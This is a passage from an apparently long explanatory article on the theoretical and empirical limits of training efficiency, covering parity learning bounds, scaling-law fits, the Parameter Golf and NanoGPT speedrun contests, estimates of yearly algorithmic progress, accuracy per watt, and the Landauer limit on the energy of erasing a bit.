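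A computer can test 230,300 sets in well under a second, but the number of sets grows roughly as n^k. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are 2.6 × 10²³ sets, so the problem needs a great deal of computation even though the minimum number of examples is still only 78.

### Why averages reveal so little

A learner cannot approach the answer gradually, because a set with three of the four correct bits predicts the labels correctly only half the time, the same as a set with none.

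This matters most for statistical-query algorithms, a class that Michael Kearns defined in the 1990s. Such an algorithm can only obtain averages of functions over the data, not individual examples, and each average may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent works in much the same way, because each parameter update is an average over many examples.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so if a function takes values between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all the candidate parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² candidates can therefore have a correlation above τ, and for the others the answer to a query may be the same as if the labels were random. With τ = 0.1, a query tests at most 100 candidates. If τ stays constant, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of candidates, or about n^k. For n = 50 and k = 4, n^k is 6.25 million, which is 27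 times the number of candidates, but the bound holds only up to a constant factor.

Edelman and colleagues apply this argument to a network with r parameters trained for T steps, which makes r × T queries. Training learns nothing about at least one of the candidate sets, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

(r × T) / (τ² × δ) ≤ ½ × (number of candidates).

Estimating gradients to within an error of τ takes about 1/τ² examples. Model size, training steps and examples can therefore substitute for one another, but their product has to grow with the number of candidates. A developer can also accept a small success probability δ and restart training many times. The proof allows worst-case gradient errors of up to τ, but the errors in real training are not worst-case.

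### An algorithm outside the class

If all the labels are correct, Gaussian elimination, a method from school algebra, finds the answer quickly. Each of the n bits is treated as an unknown that is 1 if the bit counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives an equation, because the unknowns at the positions where the string has a one must add up to an odd number if the label is 1 and an even number otherwise. Slightly more than n examples determine all the unknowns, and solving the equations takes about n³ steps. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, that is a billion steps, whereas an exhaustive search would have 2.6 × 10²³ candidates to check.

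The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination, which uses each example exactly instead of relying on averages over examples. But Gaussian elimination fails when labels can be wrong, because a single false equation can make the solution wrong. If one label in ten is wrong, a random set of 50 equations is entirely correct about once in 200 attempts, and a set of 500 about once in 10²³. Researchers believe that with noisy labels, every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, and several encryption schemes rely on this conjecture.

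The statistical-query bound applies only to a class of algorithms, so it does not show that the problem itself is hard. Even if gradient descent provably needs a lot of computation to learn something, another kind of method might need less. A trained model could even run such a method itself, since a transformer that writes intermediate steps can carry out Gaussian elimination on examples in its prompt.

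### How close gradient descent comes

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on sparse parity with n of 10, 20 or 30 and k of 2, 3 or 4. For fifteen network designs and every batch size from 1 to 1,024, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 attempts. The number of steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, as in the lower bound. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 examples.

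"Near the limit" describes this result only loosely, because the exponent of n may be a multiple of k. On larger problems, the number of steps also grew faster than expected from the small cases.

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that the network was learning before the drop, not searching at random. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but in a million runs none did. The gradient differs slightly between the bits that determine the answer and those that don't, and training amplifies this difference long before the error falls.

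Edelman and colleagues ran about 200,000 training runs on two-layer networks, varying the width from 10 to 100,000 neurons and the data from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks needed fewer examples and fewer steps, and succeeded more often. If a neuron starts with connections to only s of the n input bits, chosen at random, these include all k relevant bits with a probability of about (s/n)^k. A neuron connected to all k needs far fewer examples to find them, and width helps because a wider network is more likely to contain such a neuron. In their theorem, a network with small s needs about n^k neurons but only about n² log n examples, while a network with s proportional to n can be small but needs about n^(k+1) examples.

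Sparse parity is an extreme case because knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the label. Edelman and colleagues cite evidence from Abbe and colleagues that, for other functions of a few bits, training time depends on the largest number of new bits the learner has to find at once. If the label also depended on the first bit alone, then on the first two together, and so on, a network could find the bits one at a time. Text probably offers many such intermediate steps, since a model that knows only which words are common predicts better than chance. The parity bound is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes to learn language.

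### Irreducible loss

For text, researchers fit formulas to measured losses, and these formulas have to account for the irreducible loss. Suppose the next token is one of two words, each with a true probability of one half. A model that gives each word one half has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.74 bits. In general,

average loss = (true uncertainty of the text) + (cost of using the wrong probabilities).

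The first term is the irreducible loss. The second term is the reducible loss, which is never negative and is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

The irreducible loss depends on how much earlier text the predictor receives. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the uncertainty per token falls as T^(−0.12), where T is the length of the earlier text. By that estimate, ten times as much context reduces the uncertainty by about a quarter.

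Researchers estimate the irreducible loss of ordinary text as the level at which a fitted loss curve would flatten out. They can't measure it directly because nobody knows the true probabilities.

### The cost of halving the reducible loss

The simplest formula for the loss L after training with compute C is

L = E + a × C^(−b),

where E is the irreducible loss and a and b are constants. To halve the reducible loss, a developer needs a new budget C′ for which a × C′^(−b) is half of a × C^(−b). The constant a cancels, leaving (C′/C)^b = 2, and therefore

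C′ = 2^(1/b) × C.

With b = 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes 2^10 (about a thousand) times as much compute. Halving it again takes another factor of a thousand.

Kaplan and colleagues established such power laws for language models in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Hoffmann and colleagues, who introduced a model called Chinchilla in 2022, used the same kind of formula as the capability-density estimates, but with the irreducible loss E included:

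L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with N parameters and D training tokens. The two teams disagreed about how to divide compute between N and D. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the disagreement with two-layer transformers and found that it depends on whether N includes the table that turns tokens into vectors. They also found that leaving out E can understate the exponents by more than a factor of two, because a curve that levels off toward a floor looks shallower than it is.

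Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, add one exponent to Hoffmann's formula:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

When k is below 1, extra data help a large model more than a small one. At k = 1 the formula is the same as Hoffmann's. For a fixed compute budget of 6 × N × D, the best choice of N and D keeps A/N^α and B/D^β in constant proportion as the budget grows. Both then fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which gives

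b = k × αβ/(α + β).

Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to the 404 published Farseer training runs and to 134 runs of their own. The models in these runs have 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The fitted exponents imply the following compute requirements.

| Runs | Formula | E | b | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Hoffmann (k = 1) | 0.45 | 0.127 | × 230 |
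| Farseer | with k = 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.072 | × 15,000 |
| Videau and colleagues | Hoffmann (k = 1) | 1.75 | 0.162 | × 72 |
| Videau and colleagues | with k = 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.105 | × 740 |

On these fits, each doubling of compute removes only 5% to 11% of the reducible loss. Much of the difference between the compute requirements comes from E, the loss floor, because a formula with a lower floor treats more of the loss as reducible. For a model with a total loss of 2.0 on the Farseer scale, Hoffmann's formula predicts that reaching 1.9 takes 1.7 times as much compute, while the formula with k predicts 2.1 times. For reaching 1.2, Hoffmann's formula predicts 300 times as much compute and the formula with k predicts 1,400 times.

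The formula with k predicted the largest withheld runs in Videau and colleagues' own set better than Hoffmann's formula did, with an average error of 0.7% compared with 5.2%. On the largest Farseer runs, the errors were 2.3% and 2.5%, too close to decide between the two formulas. Videau and colleagues warn that E and k trade off against each other and that none of the runs is large enough for the loss to flatten. They do not interpret the Farseer floor of 0.03 as evidence that text is almost perfectly predictable.

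Loss curves from whole training runs, not only final losses, can help to estimate the irreducible loss. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), Qiu, Xiao and colleagues trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on generated images and chess games. After they subtracted the estimated irreducible loss and rescaled the curves, the curves for all model sizes matched throughout training. On the image data, the curves separated when they subtracted a value far from the estimate. They did not apply this check to ordinary text.

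The formula also describes only the compute needed to lower prediction loss, not to learn a particular skill. Benchmark scores can rise steeply over a small range of losses.

### Constants and exponents

A better training method can change either a or b. If it multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale, it reduces a but not b, so halving the reducible loss still takes 2^(1/b) times as much compute. Researchers usually express yearly gains in training efficiency as such multipliers. Raising b helps more as compute budgets grow. If b rose from 0.10 to 0.15, halving the reducible loss would take about 100 times as much compute instead of about 1,000.

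It therefore matters whether b comes from the text, in which case every method would face it, or from the way models learn. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, derive b from the frequency of patterns. They assume that text consists of separate patterns and that the K-th most common has a frequency proportional to K^(−z), with z above 1. A model learns the most common patterns first, and once it has learned K of them, the reducible loss is the combined frequency of the rest, which is proportional to K^(−(z−1)).

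How fast K grows depends on the resource in short supply. Among D examples, a pattern with frequency p appears about D × p times, so the learner meets patterns down to a frequency of about 1/D. This gives K proportional to D^(1/z) and a loss that falls as D^(−(z−1)/z). Requiring several appearances instead of one changes only the constant. When compute is scarce, rare patterns are at a further disadvantage because training also corrects them more slowly each time they appear. Zou and colleagues assume that learning a pattern takes a time proportional to 1/p^g, where g depends on the training process, and obtain

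b = (z − 1) / (z × g).

With z = 1.5 and g = 2, the exponent is 1/6, and halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute but only 8 times as much data. With z = 1.2, where rare patterns make up more of the text, halving the loss takes about 4,000 times as much compute.

In this theory, the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, affects only a, because the theory assumes that every optimizer has the same g. Zou and colleagues suggest two ways to raise b: removing rare patterns from the data, which raises z, and changing the order or weight of examples, which may lower g. Removing rare patterns from training does not teach the model to predict them when they appear in later text. The experiments used artificial data with 1,000 tokens, where g was about 2.03. They did not test the formula on text.

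In *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, Sous and Winer (2026) also attribute the exponents to rare events, such as an unusual medical term that reveals a lot about a text. Their linear model cannot learn a feature that never appears in the training data, no matter how many parameters the model has. As a result, the loss falls at different rates with model size and with data, and the best use of a fixed budget shifts toward more data.

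Barkeshli and colleagues show that a power law can have sources other than rare patterns. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a graph with about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. Neither the graph nor the walks had a power law in their frequencies, yet the loss still fell as a power of model size and of data. The exponent for data was about 0.75. A program that counts how often each point follows another has a reducible loss inversely proportional to the amount of data, an exponent of 1. To cut the reducible loss by a factor of 100, the program needs 100 times as much data and the transformer about 460 times as much. The data were the same, so the difference comes from the method. The program is designed to assume that only the current point matters, while the transformer has to learn this.

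Replacing web text with text from simpler and simpler generators steadily changed the exponent for model size, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. Both the data and the method seem to affect how fast the loss falls.

### Can a better optimizer change the exponent?

In simple models, changing the optimizer can improve the scaling exponent. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) proves that adjusting an optimizer's memory of past gradients to the size of the model gives a better exponent than plain gradient descent. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured exponents for model size in a related model, in which training adjusts only the last layer of a random network. On data with a spectrum like that of natural language, the exponent was 0.12 with gradient descent and 0.31 with the natural gradient, which rescales each correction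 by its effect on the network's output. Halving the loss would take a model about 320 times as large with gradient descent and about 9 times as large with the natural gradient.

Evidence from more realistic networks is weaker. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* notes that the widely used optimizer Adam seems to improve mainly the constant. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports that plain gradient descent and Adam gave the same final exponent on two datasets of small images, although gradient descent needed many more passes through the data.

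Ferbach and colleagues trained transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on web text. AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as their new optimizer to reach the same loss. The new optimizer's advantage grew with scale, as a better exponent would predict, while that of another optimizer, Muon, shrank. But any improvement in the exponent b is small. Training the model with 2.6 billion parameters took about 250 times as much compute as training the one with 186 million. Even if the entire 1.4-fold advantage had built up over that range, b would be only about 6% higher. Starting from b = 0.10, halving the reducible loss would then take about 700 times as much compute instead of about 1,000 times. The data also fit an advantage that levels off at larger scales, so the trend may not continue.

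### No proven limit for text

No one has proved whether transformers are near the best possible exponent on text. The parity bound relies on an exact definition of the data, which text lacks. A proof would need a mathematical description of text that is simple enough to analyze and accurate enough for the result to apply to real text. Zou and colleagues' patterns and Sous and Winer's features are simple enough to analyze, but neither team has shown that real text fits its description.

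Zhao treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because its slope can differ between ranges of model size and data. Videau and colleagues' two formulas show how much this matters. They fit the Farseer runs about equally well at the largest sizes, but at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs the optimal ratio is about 380 training tokens per parameter under Hoffmann's formula and 20 to 40 under the other. The fitted exponents describe what present methods achieve on particular data. People learn language from far less text than these models do, which suggests that data could be used much more efficiently, but it does not show how much computation that would take.

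## How much more a fixed budget has come to yield

Nobody can yet calculate the lowest loss that a given number of parameters and operations allows, but researchers can measure how much more the same budget already yields with better methods. Contests with fixed rules give the cleanest measurements, because every entrant uses the same hardware and publishes the code. Developers of large models change size, data and methods together, so researchers can only estimate the gain from methods alone. Their estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

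### A language model in 16 megabytes

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, which limited entries to 16 megabytes and ten minutes of training on eight H100 processors, ran from March 18 to April 30, 2026. At 16-bit precision an H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, so the training budget was

8 × 600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take 10,000 times as much. Entrants competed for the lowest loss on unseen text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and had a separate ten minutes to run their models on that text.

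More than 1,000 people took part, and OpenAI reports that the vast majority mentioned using AI coding agents. OpenAI reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard itself. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks machine-learning results, lists the 48 accepted entries, including the starting model. The best accepted losses on selected dates were:

| Date (2026) | Loss, bits per byte | Some of the methods in the entry |
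|---|---|---|
| March 18 | 1.2244 | Starting model with 9 layers |
| March 19 | 1.1556 | 6-bit parameters, more context for each prediction |
| March 23 | 1.1194 | 11 layers, learning during evaluation |
| April 9 | 1.0798 | Vocabulary of 8,192 tokens instead of 1,024 |
| April 19 | 1.0655 | Special tokens that mark capital letters |
| April 30 | 1.0576 | Training on longer and longer passages |
| May 1 | 1.0565 | More sample data for rounding the parameters |

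Entrants achieved 63% of the total reduction in the first five days. The last entry arrived after the deadline, but OpenAI accepted it.

Under the size limit, entrants must choose between many low-precision parameters and fewer high-precision ones. At 8 bits each, 16 MB holds 16 million parameters, and at 6 bits it holds 21 million. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that moving from 8 bits to 6 freed about 4 MB, which entrants used for two more layers and wider feed-forward blocks. Going below 6 bits did not help further. One entry fit 73.7 million ternary parameters into about 14.6 MB, at 1.585 bits each, but its loss of 1.157 was worse than the record at the time, 1.1194.

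Several gains came from using the evaluation time better. The starting model processed the test text in separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so it had almost no context for the first tokens of each block. Moving the block forward 64 tokens at a time gives each scored token at least 960 tokens of context. This lowered the loss by 0.032 without changing any parameters, but it takes 16 times as many forward passes.

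Entrants also found ways to add computation without adding parameters. *Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, a 2026 blog post about the contest, describes how the best models ran three of their 11 layers three times, for a total of 17 layer passes. The extra passes slow down training, so the models skipped them for the first 35% of the ten minutes.

The best models also kept learning during the evaluation. After scoring each passage, the program trained the model on it. The rules allowed this because every prediction still depended only on earlier text. But by the end of the evaluation, the model contained information that was not in the 16 MB file, so its loss is not strictly that of a 16 MB model.

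For comparison, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 takes up 248 MB at 16 bits and had a loss of 1.07 on a different sample of web text. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but seven years of better methods and data seem to have made up for a file about 16 times smaller.

### Which gains held up

Paudel and Sheshappanavar searched the documentation of the submissions for 84 techniques. For each technique, they subtracted the average loss of the submissions that used it from the average loss of those that did not. They had usable scores for 1,430 submissions, after leaving out 48 with a loss below 0.9 because their models had probably been trained on the test text.

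By this measure, the rounding method GPTQ lowered the loss by 0.155, and Brotli, a better compression program, lowered it by 0.149. Each figure is almost as large as the 0.168 reduction over the whole contest, so they cannot both be real effects. Entrants who joined late copied the best existing entry, with all its techniques, so each technique's figure includes gains from the others.

To reduce this bias, Paudel and Sheshappanavar repeated the comparison among the 429 submissions with a loss below 1.10. Almost every gain shrank to about zero, and the gains for GPTQ, Brotli and repeated layers became slightly negative. These techniques can still be useful, since more than half of the strong submissions used GPTQ and the rest had found some other way to do well. The 429 submissions used 222 combinations of the twelve most common techniques, and no combination appeared in more than 6% of them.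 Many partly interchangeable methods seem to lead to about the same loss.

Submissions that mixed the network's predictions with n-gram backoff, a table of which tokens or bytes tend to follow which, kept a large advantage. Their loss was 0.080 lower than the others' (95% interval 0.06 to 0.10). N-gram backoff is decades older than modern neural networks.

This result is doubtful, however, because entrants reported most of the scores themselves and OpenAI had verified only 61. All 429 submissions had losses below 1.10, so the average was below 1.10 without n-gram backoff and below 1.02 with it. The average loss claimed with n-gram backoff was therefore much lower than the best loss OpenAI ever verified, 1.0565.

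*Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM* explains how such scores arose. Some entrants combined the network with PPM, a method that predicts text byte by byte, which required converting the network's token probabilities into byte probabilities. When the network gave an n-byte token probability p, they assigned each of its bytes a probability of p^(1/n), which makes the byte probabilities add up to more than 1.

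Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.25 to each of four two-letter tokens with different first letters. Encoding the right token takes 2 bits, all of them for the first letter, because the first letter determines the second. The faulty formula gives each letter a probability of √0.25 = 0.5, so the probabilities of the four possible first letters add up to 2. A byte table gives each first letter 0.25 and the correct second letter 1. Averaging the faulty probabilities with the table's gives 0.375 for the first letter and 0.75 for the second, which lowers the calculated code length to about 1.8 bits. With correct probabilities, averaging leaves it at 2 bits, because the network's letter probabilities are the same as the table's.

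According to the blog post, PPM gave no gain when entrants calculated the probabilities correctly. The final record still used a simple n-gram method that works on whole tokens, but it must have contributed little, since the last two records differ by only 0.001.

On the last day, several entrants reported losses of 1.043 and 1.047 after training on 80% of the test text. The test covered documents 0 to 49,999 of the collection, and their training data began at document 10,000. Most of them had copied a faulty script without noticing the error. The mistake lowered the loss by only about 0.015, possibly because a 16 MB model can memorize so little text.

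### Training to a fixed loss

The amount of extra compute needed to match this 14% reduction in loss depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, lowering the loss from 1.2244 to 1.0565 bits per byte through compute alone would take 14 times as much compute if the irreducible loss were 0.5, and more than 1,000 times as much if it were 0.9. This calculation assumes that the model can grow along with the compute, which the size limit prevents.

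The NanoGPT speedrun avoids the problem by fixing the loss and measuring the time. Entrants train a model with about 124 million parameters on eight H100s until its loss on unseen FineWeb text reaches 3.28 nats (4.73 bits) per token, the loss of a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. By June, according to a post listed by the link aggregator Backlist (2026), an AI system from Recursive SI had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. That brought the total speedup to 35-fold.

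The NanoGPT speedrun record fell 15-fold in the first eight months, to about three minutes, and then barely moved for half a year. A reader commenting on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) recalls the impression that the contest had saturated. Beginning in July 2025, entrants cut the record by another 20% within three months.

The post lists sixteen changes behind that drop, each saving between half a second and four seconds. They include different batch sizes for different parts of the model, a faster attention library, and loading data while the processors are busy with the previous batch. Since then, entrants have nearly halved the time again.

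METR sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, methods adapted from other work for a factor of 3.0, and inventions made for the speedrun for a factor of 1.6. One record came from a 30% speedup after switching to a newly released attention library. Most of the first 20 records brought an old training program up to date with published research. Only one of them came from a new invention, the optimizer Muon, compared with a third of the later records. Developers have since used Muon to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

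Almost all of the speedup comes from needing fewer operations. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach estimates that other improvements, such as running the chips closer to their top speed, contributed a factor of only 1.1. Much of the work on those improvements was already done when the contest began in 2024. According to METR, Parker Whitfill estimates a 707-fold speedup on the same hardware since the original GPT-2 of 2019, including gains from software and number formats that make a chip faster.

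### What a flat record means

The speedrun shows why a flat record is weak evidence of a limit. The record had leveled off at about three minutes in June 2025, but a year later it was 77 seconds. Progress had slowed because the entrants had run out of published methods to import, and finding new ones took longer.

Parameter Golf's record also flattened, but the contest lasted only six weeks, which left no time for such a recovery. Most entrants refined the leading entry instead of trying a different approach, and OpenAI noted that many submissions were small changes to existing ones. The slow progress shows that small changes to the leading design had stopped helping much, but a different design might still do much better.

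Narrow rules can also make progress level off. In one track of the speedrun, entrants may change only the optimizer, the training schedule, the starting values of the parameters and some settings, and the record is measured in training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI coding agents did about 10,000 training runs in this track, using about 14,000 hours on H200 processors. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. This is some evidence that tuning such settings can improve the current design only a little more, but it doesn't cover changes to the model or the data.

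Two other effects are likely to make the records level off even if methods keep improving. Gundlach points out that the speedrun's clock includes loading data and preparing the software, which take up a growing share of the time as runs get shorter. Measuring operations instead would avoid this. He thinks, though not on the basis of a calculation, that the operations and data needed for training could still fall by several orders of magnitude, especially if the rules allowed larger changes to the architecture. The second effect is noise in the results. The last Parameter Golf record was 0.001 lower than the one before, and entrants had to average three training runs to show that the difference was probably real. Smaller improvements would take more runs to confirm, and the extra compute discourages people from trying.

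Chess allows a comparison over a longer period, because anyone can run a modern program on hardware as slow as that of the past. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated that Stockfish, a modern chess program, would play at the same level on a 100-megahertz desktop processor from 1994. By that estimate, better programs have had the same effect as about 100 times more compute. The best desktop chess in 1994 was much weaker, and no results up to then would have shown how much better the same processor could play. Hippke also found that programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than classical programs do, so the best method for a large budget may be a poor choice for a small one.

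### Estimates for large models

Researchers estimate how much less compute it takes each year to train a large language model to a given level of performance. The best-known estimate is from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 collected published results from models released between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a formula relating loss, compute and release date. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The models differ in size, data and training quality, and the fitted formula has to separate these effects from progress in methods.

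In their paper on the origin of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. For training runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which is close to the budget of Parameter Golf, they interpolate a total gain of 155-fold from 2012 to 2023, or a factor of 1.58 a year.

Gundlach also derives a yearly rate from the speedrun. A 31-fold speedup in 22 months would be about 6.5-fold a year, but the starting program used methods not much better than GPT-2's. He therefore spreads a gain of about 30-fold over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 and gets 1.6-fold a year.

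Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports faster gains than earlier work, though it describes the results as broadly consistent. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, argued that one kind of progress might reach 60-fold a year.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
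| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | Loss | 1.58× |
| Gundlach, NanoGPT speedrun | Loss, training data and approximate size | 1.6× |
| Gundlach, speedrun with better use of data | Performance of GPT-2 | 2.2× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss | 2.8× |
| Scher (2025) | Benchmark score reached earlier by another model | up to 60× |

### Why the estimates differ

Better training text explains part of the difference. Everyone in the speedrun trains on the same text, so its record doesn't measure the benefit of better text. OpenAI probably trained the largest GPT-2 model on about 100 billion tokens, counting about ten passes over the same text. The researcher Andrej Karpathy matched that model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of newer text. He matched the smallest GPT-2 model's score with fewer than 10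 billion.

If improvements in data and its use are worth another factor of ten, the total gain since 2019 is about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. Gundlach thinks that better text accounts for only a factor of 2 to 4, and that the rest of the tenfold gain comes from not repeating the same text and from choosing a better amount of it. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI never published GPT-2's training details and the newer text may resemble HellaSwag's questions more closely.

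Scale can make a much larger difference to how much compute an innovation saves. Suppose that two training methods reach the same loss with 10¹⁵ FLOPs, but that the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.10) with the old method and as C^(−0.15) with the new one. The old method then needs 32 times as much compute to match a run of 10¹⁸ FLOPs with the new method, and 32,000 times as much to match a run of 10²⁴ FLOPs.

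The move from LSTM networks to transformers changed the exponent, but Gundlach and colleagues found little sign of a difference in exponents for most other innovations. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and the experiments on small models explained less than a hundredth of it. After extrapolating the scale-dependent gains to larger training runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 6,930. They assumed that the exponents stay the same well beyond the sizes they tested.

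Progress at a small, fixed budget can therefore be slow while the same research greatly improves large training runs. Other methods help small models but not large ones, and Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, expects this to be true of some of its tricks. Speedrun methods improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost as much as a 124-million-parameter one. However, the larger model is only 12 times the size of the smaller, and the gap between these models and the largest ones in use is far greater.

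The small-scale experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, while the yearly rate from the speedrun implies a 6.8-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that speedrun entrants have tuned their programs to that one test, that some of the methods fail at other scales, and that the experiments missed some innovations.

The highest estimates measure what researchers call catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a known result. If one company sets a benchmark record with a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOPs, and a year later another company reaches the same score with 10²⁵, the compute needed has fallen tenfold. Frontier progress is how much better a model the first company could now train with 10²⁶ FLOPs, expressed as the extra compute it would have needed with the old methods. The two rates would be equal if every new method helped equally at every level of ability, but catching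 up is easier.

A company that is catching up knows that the result is possible and often how the leader achieved it. It can also train its model on answers written by the stronger one. The weaker model's total then omits the compute that went into the stronger model, although the weaker model could not have reached its score with so little compute of its own otherwise. Benchmark contamination can add to the advantage. The 3.3-month doubling time for capability density has the same weakness, since it also measures how quickly small models reach scores that larger ones had already achieved.

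A rate of 60-fold a year is therefore a poor basis for predicting the frontier, because it describes how fast the resources needed for an existing ability shrink. Multiplying it by the growth in computing power to estimate the next leading model's effective compute would count the leader's own earlier work as an improvement in methods. The estimates between 1.6-fold and 2.8-fold are closer to the right quantity for that calculation, but they mostly describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, up to 2023. They leave out later gains from training models to reason and from using computation better when answering.

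It is hard to infer from the yearly rates how close these methods are to a limit. Training efficiency has improved by orders of magnitude, with no sign of a halt in the estimates, but a steady rate so far would look the same whether the best possible method were 10 times or a million times better than today's.

### Accuracy per watt

These estimates count operations or time on a fixed set of chips. *Intelligence per Watt* also includes improvements in chips, and divides the share of questions a model answers correctly by the average power the chip uses while answering. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested small local models on about a million questions, including 500,000 real chat prompts. They counted an answer to a chat prompt as correct if another model judged it at least as good as the answer from Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model.

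They paired the best local model of each year with the best local chip.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Share answered correctly | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00180 | 0.00418 |
| Power implied by these figures | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |

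The last row is power in watts, calculated by dividing the share of correct answers by accuracy per watt. Power fell from 293 to 171 watts, which is the factor of 1.7 that Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to chips. The rise in accuracy is the factor of 3.1 that they attribute to models.

This division is approximate because the model and the chip changed together. The power a chip uses depends partly on the model it runs, and some models fit only on newer chips. GPT-OSS-120B takes about 60 GB at 4 bits per parameter, but the 2023 chip has only 24 GB of memory. Some of the gain credited to models therefore depended on chips with more memory.

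GPT-OSS-120B is also about 2.5 times as large as Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion of them for each token. Part of the threefold rise in accuracy comes from this increase in size, so it overstates the gain from better training at a fixed number of parameters. Llama-3.1-8B gives a cleaner comparison. It has about a sixth as many parameters as Mixtral and uses fewer for each token, yet it answered twice as many questions correctly.

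The hardware factor also depends on the choice of chips. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same models on Nvidia's B200, a data-center processor, accuracy per watt was 1.4 times as high as on the M4 Max, and accuracy per joule was 1.6 to 2.3 times as high. Both chips processed one question at a time, so the difference did not come from batching. They attribute it to the B200's faster memory and specialized circuits, which local chips could also adopt.

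## The minimum energy of an operation

Chips can get more efficient only until they reach the least energy an operation requires. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum that thermodynamics sets for any computer that erases information.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

At the level of single particles, the laws of physics never turn two different starting states into the same final state. Erasing a memory cell sets it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, so the difference between the two cases must survive outside the cell. If it goes into another memory cell, the computer has only moved the bit. Otherwise it goes into the random motion of the surrounding molecules, where nobody can recover it.

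Erasing a bit halves the number of states that the memory can be in, so the number of possible states of the surroundings must at least double. Entropy is k × ln W, where W is the number of states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Doubling W adds k × ln 2 to the entropy, and at a temperature T this takes

heat per erased bit ≥ k × T × ln 2.

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Cooling the chip does not reduce the total energy needed. At 3 kelvin the limit is a hundred times lower, but even a perfect refrigerator would release a hundred times as much heat into the room as it removed from the chip. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) makes the same argument about the energy needed to overcome thermal noise.

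The heat from erasing one bit is too small to measure directly, so experimenters calculate it from the movements of a tiny particle. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe a memory made of a single particle in a trap with two resting places, which stand for 0 and 1. The average heat fell toward the Landauer limit as they erased the bit more slowly.

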